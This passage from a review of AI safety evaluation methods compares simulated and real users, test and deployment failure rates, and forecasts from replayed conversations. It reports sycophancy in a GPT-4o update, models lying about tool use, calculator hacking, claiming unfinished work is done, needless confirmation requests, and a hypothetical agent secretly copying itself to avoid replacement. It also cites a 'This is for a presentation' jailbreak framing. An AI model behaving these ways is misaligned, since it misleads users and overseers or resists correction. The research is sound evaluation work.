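People who used the models chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answers. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

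Simulated patients lost some information too, but much less than people did. Their results also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients chose the right level of care 10 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, people did so only 2 to 3 points more often. Simulated patients' scores for naming conditions were unrelated to people's scores. Simulated patients also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

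The evidence about individual scenarios is weaker than the evidence that simulated patients did better than people, because each estimated relationship is based on only ten scenarios. All the models involved date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, although Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users.

The study measured how well a person and a model made a decision together. A developer could make a model less likely to give dangerous advice and still see little improvement if people continued to leave out important symptoms. Any estimate of harm in real use has to include the behavior of both the person and the model.

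*Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) is more favourable to simulated patients. When GPT-4o played the patient, its conversations resembled those of three physicians playing patients, and the tested models showed similar trends when DeepSeek-Chat took over the role. But physicians know which symptoms matter, so they are unlikely to omit the details that Bean and colleagues' participants often left out. Two simulators can also agree because they have the same faults.

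### Users who disagree with the model

Some safety tests measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should not. A simulated user may dispute the model's answers to test whether it gives in. The test works only if the simulated user disputes answers when real people would.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used conversations from WildChat, in which people were pursuing their own aims rather than playing a role. In each conversation, the assistant had clearly agreed or disagreed with a position the user had stated. Huang compared the user's next message with one written from the same point by a model simulating the user. A language model judged whether each message pushed back.

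| Who wrote the next message | Pushed back after disagreement | Pushed back after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |

Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant agreed with a position that another model judged incorrect, Luna pushed back 58.1% of the time, even though the position belonged to the user it was playing. Real users pushed back 12.2% of the time.

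If Luna played the user in a sycophancy test, it would pressure the tested model mainly when the model was wrong. A model that then changed its answer might be accepting a valid correction, so the test would show little about whether the model gives in to a user who is mistaken but insistent, which is the more dangerous case.

Claude Opus 5.5 came closer to people in how much its reactions depended on disagreement, but it pushed back at least about twice as often as they did. Evaluators therefore need to check both how often a simulator pushes back and what changes that rate. These results are less certain than those for Luna because Huang ran the Claude simulators on only 200 conversations. The comparison also depends on the judge. With one of two alternative judges, there was almost no difference between Luna and real users in how they responded to disagreement.

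Simulated users can share some of real people's preferences but not others. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four versions of a chatbot and rank them, and then had GPT-4o play each participant. People and their simulated counterparts favoured sycophantic answers to about the same extent. People also preferred chatbots that behaved like a friend, but simulated users who held their own conversations did not. A developer who relied on these simulated users could miss a reason people become attached to a chatbot.

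These simulated users ranked the four versions in the same overall order as people did, but picked the individual participant's favourite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For comparison, Kirk and colleagues checked each person's ranking against that person's numerical ratings, and the two agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. Simulated users can therefore be good enough for comparing averages but nearly useless for predicting how a particular person will react. Safety often depends on predicting individual reactions, because a small group of users may suffer most of the harm.

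### What simulated users make possible

The usual arguments for simulated users are cost, privacy and repeatability. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, add that simulators can represent people with particular characteristics. Their own study needed two to three hours from each of 146 participants. It found that simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once, while people tended to work step by step.

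Time is a bigger obstacle than money to testing with real people. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, which is very little for an AI company, but collecting the data took almost eight weeks. A developer that wants to test several versions of a model before a release can't wait that long for each one, whereas simulated conversations can run overnight.

The case for simulated users is strongest when a test could harm real people. No responsible evaluator would ask someone with delusions to talk to a chatbot for hours to see whether it makes them worse. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) built simulated patients for such tests, based on 516 published psychotherapy cases. It tested how three chatbots responded to 42 simulated users in long conversations and found that GPT-4o posed the highest risk and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest. The chatbots' failures,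 which included encouraging harmful reasoning and giving inappropriate advice, resembled those that psychologists had found by playing vulnerable users themselves.

Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees also interviewed the simulated patients for 15 minutes and rated their authenticity 4.60 out of 5 on average. But a person alone with a chatbot at night may behave quite differently from a patient talking to a clinician, and the simulator was trained partly on conversations with a simulated therapist. Li and colleagues accept that their safety results depend on how well the simulator represents real patients. As in other stress tests, the failures are worth fixing, but estimating how often they occur would require evidence from real use, such as audits of mental-health systems that people already use.

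### Simulators based on real conversations

Telling a simulator to be more realistic has had mixed results. When Seshadri and colleagues asked the simulated customer to be less polite, its errors shrank for Indians, Kenyans and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but grew for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each task again had only five runs. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on the differences they had found, the average error in success rates rose from 18 to 29 percentage points. In ConvApparel, a Google collection of shopping conversations described in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, a simulator told to quit if it became too annoyed still differed noticeably from people.

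Building simulators from real conversations at least makes them sound more human. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that writes instructions for simulated users, such as to give an order number only when asked. A separate model repeatedly revises the program to make the resulting conversations more like real ones. People who read transcripts judged these simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulator. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports that simulators calibrated on user data were harder to tell from people than a simulator without a persona.

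The study of the first method then trained one agent partly on the improved simulator and another only on the standard one. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the agents succeeded 36.4% and 29.5% of the time, respectively. If each agent had half the chats, this difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Even a reliable improvement would show only that the simulator is useful for training, not that it predicts how well an agent will do with people.

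A simulator that makes agents score lower isn't necessarily more realistic either. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, says models trained on real users' messages expose weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent did score lower with one such model, UserLM-8B, than with people. But UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, and it scored only 62.0 out of 100 for overall similarity to people, compared with 76.0 for the best ordinary model. The researchers attribute the agent's low success rate to UserLM-8B's difficulty following the role-play instructions.

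So far, most of the evidence that grounding helps concerns style and task success. For safety, an evaluator would need to show that a grounded simulator elicits the same harmful responses from models, at similar rates, as the people it represents. This requires real conversations in which harm occurred, which are scarcest for the vulnerable users evaluators have most reason to simulate.

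## Cases in which test results did not match behaviour in use

Artificial prompts are the most obvious of several possible reasons why a test result might not match behaviour in use. The test may also measure a different property from the one that matters in use. Its items may be harder or easier than real requests, its author may have chosen situations that rarely arise, or the grader may score the responses badly. Evaluators need to identify the cause, because rewriting the prompts will not correct bad grading.

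### Ash, a chatbot that looked riskier in tests

Slingshot AI makes Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, so it has conversations with vulnerable users that most evaluators lack. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, ran Ash on four published test sets and then audited 20,000 real conversations. They report failure rates of 0.4% to 11.27% on the tests for suicide and self-injury. In the real conversations they found three failures, and in each one a user mentioned self-injury but received no crisis resources, such as a helpline number. They conclude that failure rates were far higher in the tests than in deployment.

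Much of this difference comes from what they counted. The 11.27% is how often Ash gave a direct answer when asked 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. A direct answer is dangerous if the question is about methods, but it may be right if someone asks how to help a suicidal friend. Clinicians had rated 11 of the questions as high or very high risk, and Ash answered these directly once in 1,100 attempts. Three other questions, all about how to help someone with suicidal thoughts, account for 79% of Ash's direct answers. In a revised version of the paper, Stamatis and colleagues accept that directness is "not by itself a safety measure".

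The 0.4% is closer to a true failure rate. It represents four harmful responses to 1,000 prompts about suicide and self-harm. The rate rose to 10% when the researchers added "This is for a presentation", a common trick for getting around safeguards. The audit of real conversations measured whether users at risk received crisis resources. A response can pass one check and fail the other, for example if it is harmless but omits a helpline number. The test and the audit could therefore give different rates even if Ash behaved identically in both.

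The audit's failure rate also depends on which conversations are counted in the denominator. A language model checked every conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury and flagged about 800. Psychologists then read flagged conversations that Ash's own safety classifier had missed. They also read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found a risk in six (1%), which suggests there were about 200 such conversations in the whole sample.

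| Three failures as a share of | Number of conversations | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Conversations flagged by the language model | About 800 | 0.38% |
| Conversations with a risk, estimated from the random sample | About 200 | 1.5% |

The 1.5% failure rate is the fairest comparison with a test in which every prompt concerns suicide or self-injury. It is 100 times the rate for all conversations. Because it rests on only six cases, the true number of conversations with a risk could be from about 70 to 430, and the failure rate between 0.7% and 4%.

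Ash provided crisis resources in all six conversations where a risk was present. Stamatis and colleagues found no failures in 600 conversations, and calculate from this that fewer than 0.5% of all conversations contain a missed risk. But with only six relevant conversations, Ash's true failure rate when a risk is present could be as high as 39%.

The environment differed too. The tests used the model alone, whereas the product has a separate classifier that reads users' messages and displays a banner with crisis resources. The failure rate in all traffic is therefore a product of three probabilities:

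P(failure) = P(risk) × P(model fails, given risk) × P(classifier misses it, given that the model fails)

Suppose that 1% of conversations contain a risk, that the model alone fails in 11.27% of these, and that the classifier catches 87% of the model's failures. The failure rate in all traffic would then be about 0.015%, the rate the audit found. The two results could therefore differ by a factor of about 750 even if every test item were realistic.

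Both parts of the paper favour the product. In the tests, Ash gave fewer harmful responses overall than any of the six general-purpose models, and the audit suggested that it was even safer in use. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth has received research funding from it. Outsiders cannot check the audit, because the conversations are private. The audit may also have missed some failures. For the second half of the sample, psychologists read only the conversations that the language model had flagged in at least three of its four checks, because the looser rule used for the first half had produced too many false alarms to review.

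### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

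OpenAI's offline evaluations, which it ran on fixed sets of inputs before release, had generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users seeking direct help with something harmful. The failure came from this gap in coverage rather than from the use of synthetic inputs, since more realistic versions of the same prompts would have missed the sycophancy too.

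An A/B test with real users did not reveal the problem either. Before the full release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of people and compared their reactions with those of other users. The inputs came from real people using the live product, so authorship and environment were both realistic, but the scoring was flawed. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which responses people preferred and how they used the product. People often like being agreed with, so a more sycophantic model could score better on these measures.

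The same kind of feedback had probably helped to cause the problem. The update's training included a new reward based on users' ratings, and OpenAI said in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then relied partly on such feedback to judge the updated model. A test is unlikely to reveal harm from raising a quantity if it scores the model on that same quantity.

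The episode is evidence against relying only on real inputs. Running the A/B test on ten times as many people with the same scoring would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. A few hundred synthetic prompts in which a user announces a reckless plan might have caught the problem, provided that the grader counted encouragement as a failure, but OpenAI does not report running such a test on the withdrawn version.

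Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had reacted positively. It later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI also says that several changes each looked beneficial when tested separately, but may have made the model sycophantic when combined. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effects worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. Testing one change at a time, or testing a model without memory, would miss these interactions.

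After the episode, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good.

### Questionnaires that measure the wrong trait

Some tests ask a model for its opinions or habits instead of giving it a task. Jung and colleagues found that scores on such questionnaires sometimes correlated negatively with behaviour. One questionnaire was a sexism scale with statements such as "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men." Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, but its reference letters for women often emphasised their warmth and generosity, which can hurt a candidate's chances.

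The racism scale was similarly misleading. The researchers asked the models to recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black users moving to large American cities, and measured how far the models steered white users towards better-off areas. Within a model family, larger models tended to show more of this bias but score lower for racism on the questionnaire.

Jung and colleagues suggest that a direct question about a sensitive topic can trigger safeguards that a request for a reference letter does not. If so, the questionnaire partly measures how well a model recognises sensitive questions. This could also help explain why sexism and racism scores were correlated (0.47), since a model that recognises sensitive questions of one kind will probably recognise the other.

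Inconsistent answers are a less convincing explanation. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answers only 19% of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options on the sexism scale, but random inconsistency would be expected to pull a correlation towards zero, not make it negative. The comparison included only 16 models and one behavioural task for each form of bias, so the weaker correlations could be due to chance.

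The questionnaires came from research on people, so perhaps they covered the wrong things. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about habits typical of language models, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers grouped into five traits. A panel of three AI judges and 151 people rated the same traits in the models' responses to 20 ordinary requests.

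| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (gives original, confident opinions) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds preambles, disclaimers and offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
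| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Of the traits measured, guardedness matters most for safety. People and AI judges agreed on it more than on any other trait, so the models clearly differed in how cautious they were. The models' descriptions of themselves did not reflect these differences. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was −0.14, and correcting for the unreliability of both measures only changed it to −0.18.

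Verbosity was a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is 71% of the highest value possible with such noisy ratings, but the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

The questionnaire met the usual internal standards. Each trait had a reliability of at least 0.93, and Contreras found the same five traits in separate analyses of the two halves of the data. However, a further check within the questionnaire revealed a problem. Some items described a habit directly and others asked the model to choose what it would do in a scenario, but the models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

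Checking the questionnaire only against AI judges could also have been misleading. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated much better with the judges' ratings than with people's, even after Contreras adjusted for length and formatting. The self-reports and the judges' ratings may reflect a shared idea of a good assistant that differs from people's. This is tentative, because the difference was barely significant (p = 0.04) and Contreras did not correct for testing several traits. Contreras also wrote the 20 requests, so the study compares two synthetic tests, one closer to ordinary use than the other.

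### Describing a situation and acting in it

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) extends the criticism to tests that describe a scenario and ask the model what it would do. In one published example, the model is a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe. Almost any current model will presumably choose correctly, so the question cannot separate safe models from unsafe ones.

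A better-written scenario still differs from the situation it describes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young imagine telling a model in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asking whether it will. An agent at a real company might instead find an email about a new model version among lunch plans and a fire safety policy. It would have to work out that the email was about its own replacement and that it could copy itself.

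The agent also has no list of options to choose from. It can take many small steps that each look harmless, and it can adjust its plan as the environment responds. The software around it may prompt it to plan and may store notes from earlier work. Answers about the scenario can predict the agent's behaviour only if none of these differences in input, output, interaction and internal processing matters much.

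In item response theory terms, describing the scenario changes the item's difficulty because the description points out the moral problem. It may also change the trait being measured. An agent that has learned to give the approved answer may still copy itself. It is also possible for an agent to be willing to copy itself but never notice the opportunity.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out when working as agents. These studies support their argument directly, but some of their other evidence is weaker because it concerns capabilities. For example, a model that can use tools answers more questions correctly, but this does not show that it is more inclined to do harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and say that whether answers predict what agents do is an open empirical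 question.

An evaluator could check whether a particular questionnaire reflects behaviour in use by comparing the answers with the actions of agents built on the same models. But the actions would have to come from realistic work, because Hsu and Arnesen found that agents also behave differently in tests and in production.

### Trick questions about bias

Researchers studying social bias had a similar dispute earlier. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) used the term "trick tests" for contrived questions designed to draw out a stereotype. They compared three measures of gender bias from these tests with the same measures in more realistic tasks. One trick test asked whether "he" or "she" in an ambiguous sentence referred to, say, a physician or a secretary. Another measured whether a male or female word was more likely to follow a phrase such as "accountant is".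 In the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English, all about people in 40 occupations.

The study covered three of Meta's Llama 2 models and four of Google's Flan-PaLM models. The middle-sized Llama model was the least biased of the three on all three trick measures. Across the three realistic tasks, the same measures gave nine comparisons, and it was the least biased in only two. A Llama model picked at random for each comparison would be the least biased in three on average. The results for the Google models were similar.

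The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results about which models were biased, so they do not provide a single correct answer against which to check the trick tests. A model that wrote balanced bedtime stories might still write stereotyped English exercises. Most likely, the tests do not measure a single trait called gender bias, so no one test could have stood in for all the others. The evidence is limited because Lum and colleagues tested only a few models, which are now old, and wrote the prompts for the realistic tasks themselves.

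Later researchers continued to use synthetic tests of bias. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) criticises the older tests for having too little variety, not resembling real conversations with chatbots, and making it hard to tell whether a model acts on a bias or can merely recognise it. It proposes generating more realistic questions to address these problems.

In one recent comparison, results from synthetic and real text agreed very well. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) tested whether a model's classification of a sentence changes when only the name in it changes. In one template, a party cannot back up its funding claims when its partners ask for proof. The right label is "not credible" whichever country is named, so if the model rates Sweden as more credible than Algeria, the name must be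 the cause.

To check their templates against real text, the researchers replaced names in news reports, social media posts, financial texts and fact-checked statements, as they had in the templates. They then calculated how far each model favoured or penalised each name in the real and the synthetic sentences. The correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.98 in the main results.

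The two results are compatible, because Lum and colleagues changed what the models had to do, while Elbouanani and colleagues kept the task the same and changed mainly who had written the sentence. Together, the studies suggest that a synthetic sentence can replace a real one in the same task, but that a result from one task may be weak evidence about another. Elbouanani and colleagues warn against applying their results to open-ended writing, which Lum and colleagues studied.

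The high correlations compare names within one model, so they do not show that synthetic sentences would rank different models correctly. Elbouanani and colleagues also had a language model rewrite some of the real sentences to remove clues such as gender or place, which may have made them more like the synthetic ones. They standardised the scores, so the correlations cannot show whether the bias was equally large in both kinds of text.

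### The same advice for different users

A test can misjudge harm even when the question is realistic and the response is typical, because the grader knows nothing about the user. In *Safe for Whom?* (2026), Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to get in shape for a big event. A moderate calorie deficit is reasonable advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

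The researchers wrote questions about health and money based on Reddit posts and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. An AI grader, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first without a user profile and then with one. The table gives the average scores for health advice.

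| Model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

The answers were identical in every column and only the grader's information changed, so neither the wording of the questions nor the models' behaviour can explain the drop. For financial advice, scores for highly vulnerable users were also about two points lower than scores without a profile.

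An average over all users can hide scores that are too high for the most vulnerable. Suppose that 80% of the people who ask GPT-5 for health advice have low vulnerability, 15% medium and 5% high. Their average score would be 5.1, the same as the score given without user profiles. But a grader without these profiles would score the advice two points too high for the high-vulnerability users, who are most likely to be hurt.

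The size of the drop is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues refined the grader's instructions by reading its reasoning, but did not check its scores against those of human experts. The grader is a language model, and it may mark down almost any advice when it is told that the user is vulnerable. Scores rose slightly for users with low vulnerability, so the grader did not penalise every answer that came with a profile. A stronger check would be to have clinicians write suitable advice for each vulnerable user and see whether the grader gives it a high score.

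The low scores also do not necessarily show a flaw in the models, because a model cannot adapt its advice to an eating disorder that the user has not mentioned. Grading with a user's profile measures the risk to that user, while grading without one is closer to measuring whether the model gave a sensible answer to the question it received. Developers need the first to estimate harm and the second to compare models fairly.

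Real users often reveal something about themselves in their prompts. Kempermann and colleagues tested prompts with added details that people said they would share, and separately prompts with details that professionals considered relevant to safety. Neither fully closed the gap between the scores with and without a user profile. Evaluators who want to know how advice affects vulnerable people therefore need to grade the same response for several kinds of user and report the scores separately.

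## Replaying real conversations to predict failures in deployment

In deployment simulation, a developer uses a new model to replay real conversations, forecasts how often the model will misbehave in real use, and counts the failures after release to check the forecast. Developers cannot check most safety scores this way, because the scores are not forecasts of behavior in real use.

### From a conversation to a forecast

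The method that Williams and colleagues developed at OpenAI has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message, which gives a "prefix", and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response to each prefix in a copy of the product.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed yet.
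4. Add anything new to the list, then freeze the instructions for the graders, which are language models. The share of responses they flag in each category is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations.

The last step shows whether the audit missed a new kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast was. It does not show whether the graders are right. If a grader misses half the harassment both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though the true rate is twice as high.

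The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories, 11 of them kinds of disallowed content, such as hate. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The main test was the forecast for GPT-5.4, because the researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight.

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they looked at the outcomes. The results below come from the second set. The researchers could not have fitted these forecasts to the outcomes, but the forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

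### How good the forecasts were

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the actual rates. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts in about 322 of every 100,000 responses and gave unsafe help with self-harm in about 4. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both.

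The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
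| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the previous model's rates. The researchers scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were right:

NLL = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of responses checked, and K is the number flagged. Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p-value = 0.66), so the result did not support the hypothesis. Three categories account for most of the difference. A large gain on lying about tools roughly cancelled a large loss on fabricated facts, and a loss on calculator hacking made the average worse.

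The simulation's prediction was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Grouping the categories this way favours the simulation in the first group, because the old rate's error equals the size of the change. Developers also don't know before a release which categories will change. Still, they mainly need warning of changes, and the simulation predicted the tripling of lying about tools almost exactly.

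### Random prompts against difficult ones

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, the set OpenAI uses in its system cards. This comparison covered nine categories of disallowed content across three releases, or 27 changes.

| Size of the actual change | Simulation predicted the direction | Challenging Prompts predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|
| At least a factor of 1.5 | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
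| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

For five of the large changes, the simulation was right and Challenging Prompts was wrong. Three of the five concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the Challenging Prompts on that subject, so the set predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right for 9 of 10 large changes and Challenging Prompts for 7.

The second registered hypothesis was that the simulation would also predict the failure rates themselves more accurately than Challenging Prompts. To turn Challenging Prompts scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category through the results of the three earlier models. The simulation was more accurate than these estimates in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), down from eight (p = 0.006) before the researchers corrected an error in the baseline. They found the error after seeing the outcomes,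 so they do not treat the final result as confirmation. The baseline estimates also have a weak basis because each line was fitted to only three points. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent crime, so the baseline forecast was 0.7 failures per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 11.4.

Challenging Prompts are real prompts that earlier models had handled badly. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of those involving hate, about 150 times its failure rate in real use. The comparison therefore shows the effect of selecting real prompts for difficulty instead of sampling them at random. It provides little evidence about whether models respond differently to prompts that a person or a model wrote for a test.

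Williams and colleagues consider Challenging Prompts a strong stand-in for conventional tests because the prompts at least come from real traffic. That is plausible, but the study did not test it. A synthetic set with the same mix of topics as real traffic might predict failures better than a set of real prompts chosen for difficulty.

### Calculator hacking and the replay environment

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found in hindsight that their audit would have caught it before that model's release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that they knew of in ChatGPT during the period, so the evidence that the audit can find new problems comes from one fairly common behaviour.

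For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The problem had become three times as common since GPT-5.2, although the simulation suggested that it had almost disappeared.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. If r(A→B) is the rate when model A answers prefixes from conversations with model B, the forecast's error splits into two factors:

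r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)]

The first factor isolates the effect of the environment by comparing replays with real use for the same model and the same kind of conversation. The second isolates the effect of the prefixes by comparing replays of two sets of conversations in the same environment. If the environment had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have lowered the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of at least eight.

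The forecast was badly wrong even though real users had written all the messages and the researchers had sampled them at random. They suspect the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the live product, which they have since fixed. Tool misuse is especially likely to depend on such details.

OpenAI now uses the method routinely. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of responses, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI compared simulations of the two models so that errors common to both would cancel. The simulation of Sol showed no calculator hacking, but this is less reassuring because OpenAI has not shown that the improved simulation reproduces the behaviour in GPT-5.4, where the old one nearly missed it.

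When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on the model's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only the error that comes from the simulated environment. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. It says it will make such checks a priority, but no one has yet published a test of the improved method's forecasts for ChatGPT against later outcomes.

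### Forecasts from public conversations

Williams and colleagues also tested forecasts from WildChat, which outside researchers can use. They had three models replay 100,000 of its conversations and compared the results with the models' actual failure rates in ChatGPT. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat can therefore give a rough estimate of a failure rate, but it is a poor basis for choosing between similar models.

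The companion post by Sheahan and Carroll, which also contains the comparison of model rankings, reports larger errors than the paper. For misaligned behaviour, the average error was a factor of 3.6 in the post and 2.5 in the paper. They explain that they ran the analysis on additional models. The post covers five models, including the older o3, and the paper covers three. The categories also differ slightly. The post's figure is probably the better guide for someone testing an unfamiliar model, because the post covers a more varied set of models.

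Across all categories in the post, 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. With a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 responses, the actual rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

The forecasts were worst for six agent-related categories, such as lying about tools and claiming to have completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. The smallest possible error is a factor of 1, so these six categories would average at least 37. They also make up most of the eight categories behind the factor of 3.6, so the two figures cannot be the same kind of average. A few enormous misses probably explain the difference. WildChat contains little of the long, tool-based work in which these failures occur.

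WildChat's conversations are old, but they can still reveal new problems. When they were replayed with GPT-5.1, the model showed calculator hacking at about the same rate as in real use, even though the conversations took place before it existed.

Outsiders also cannot see a model's full private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge misaligned behaviour. Without it, the average error in the post rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, presumably because a grader cannot tell from a confident answer alone that the model was uncertain. Nobody has checked WildChat forecasts against real use of another company's models. They may work less well there, since WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT.

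### Simulating tools for agents

An agent's work can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, servers and web pages that have since changed. Restoring all of them is often impossible, and using live systems is too risky, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' outputs.

They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Four kinds of help raised the share of simulated endings that a judge mistook for real ones from 11.6% to 49.5%, and each serves a different purpose:

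- The record of the original session lets it give identical replies to identical calls. It also reproduces outages, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- A copy of the code from that time lets it run commands and return real results.
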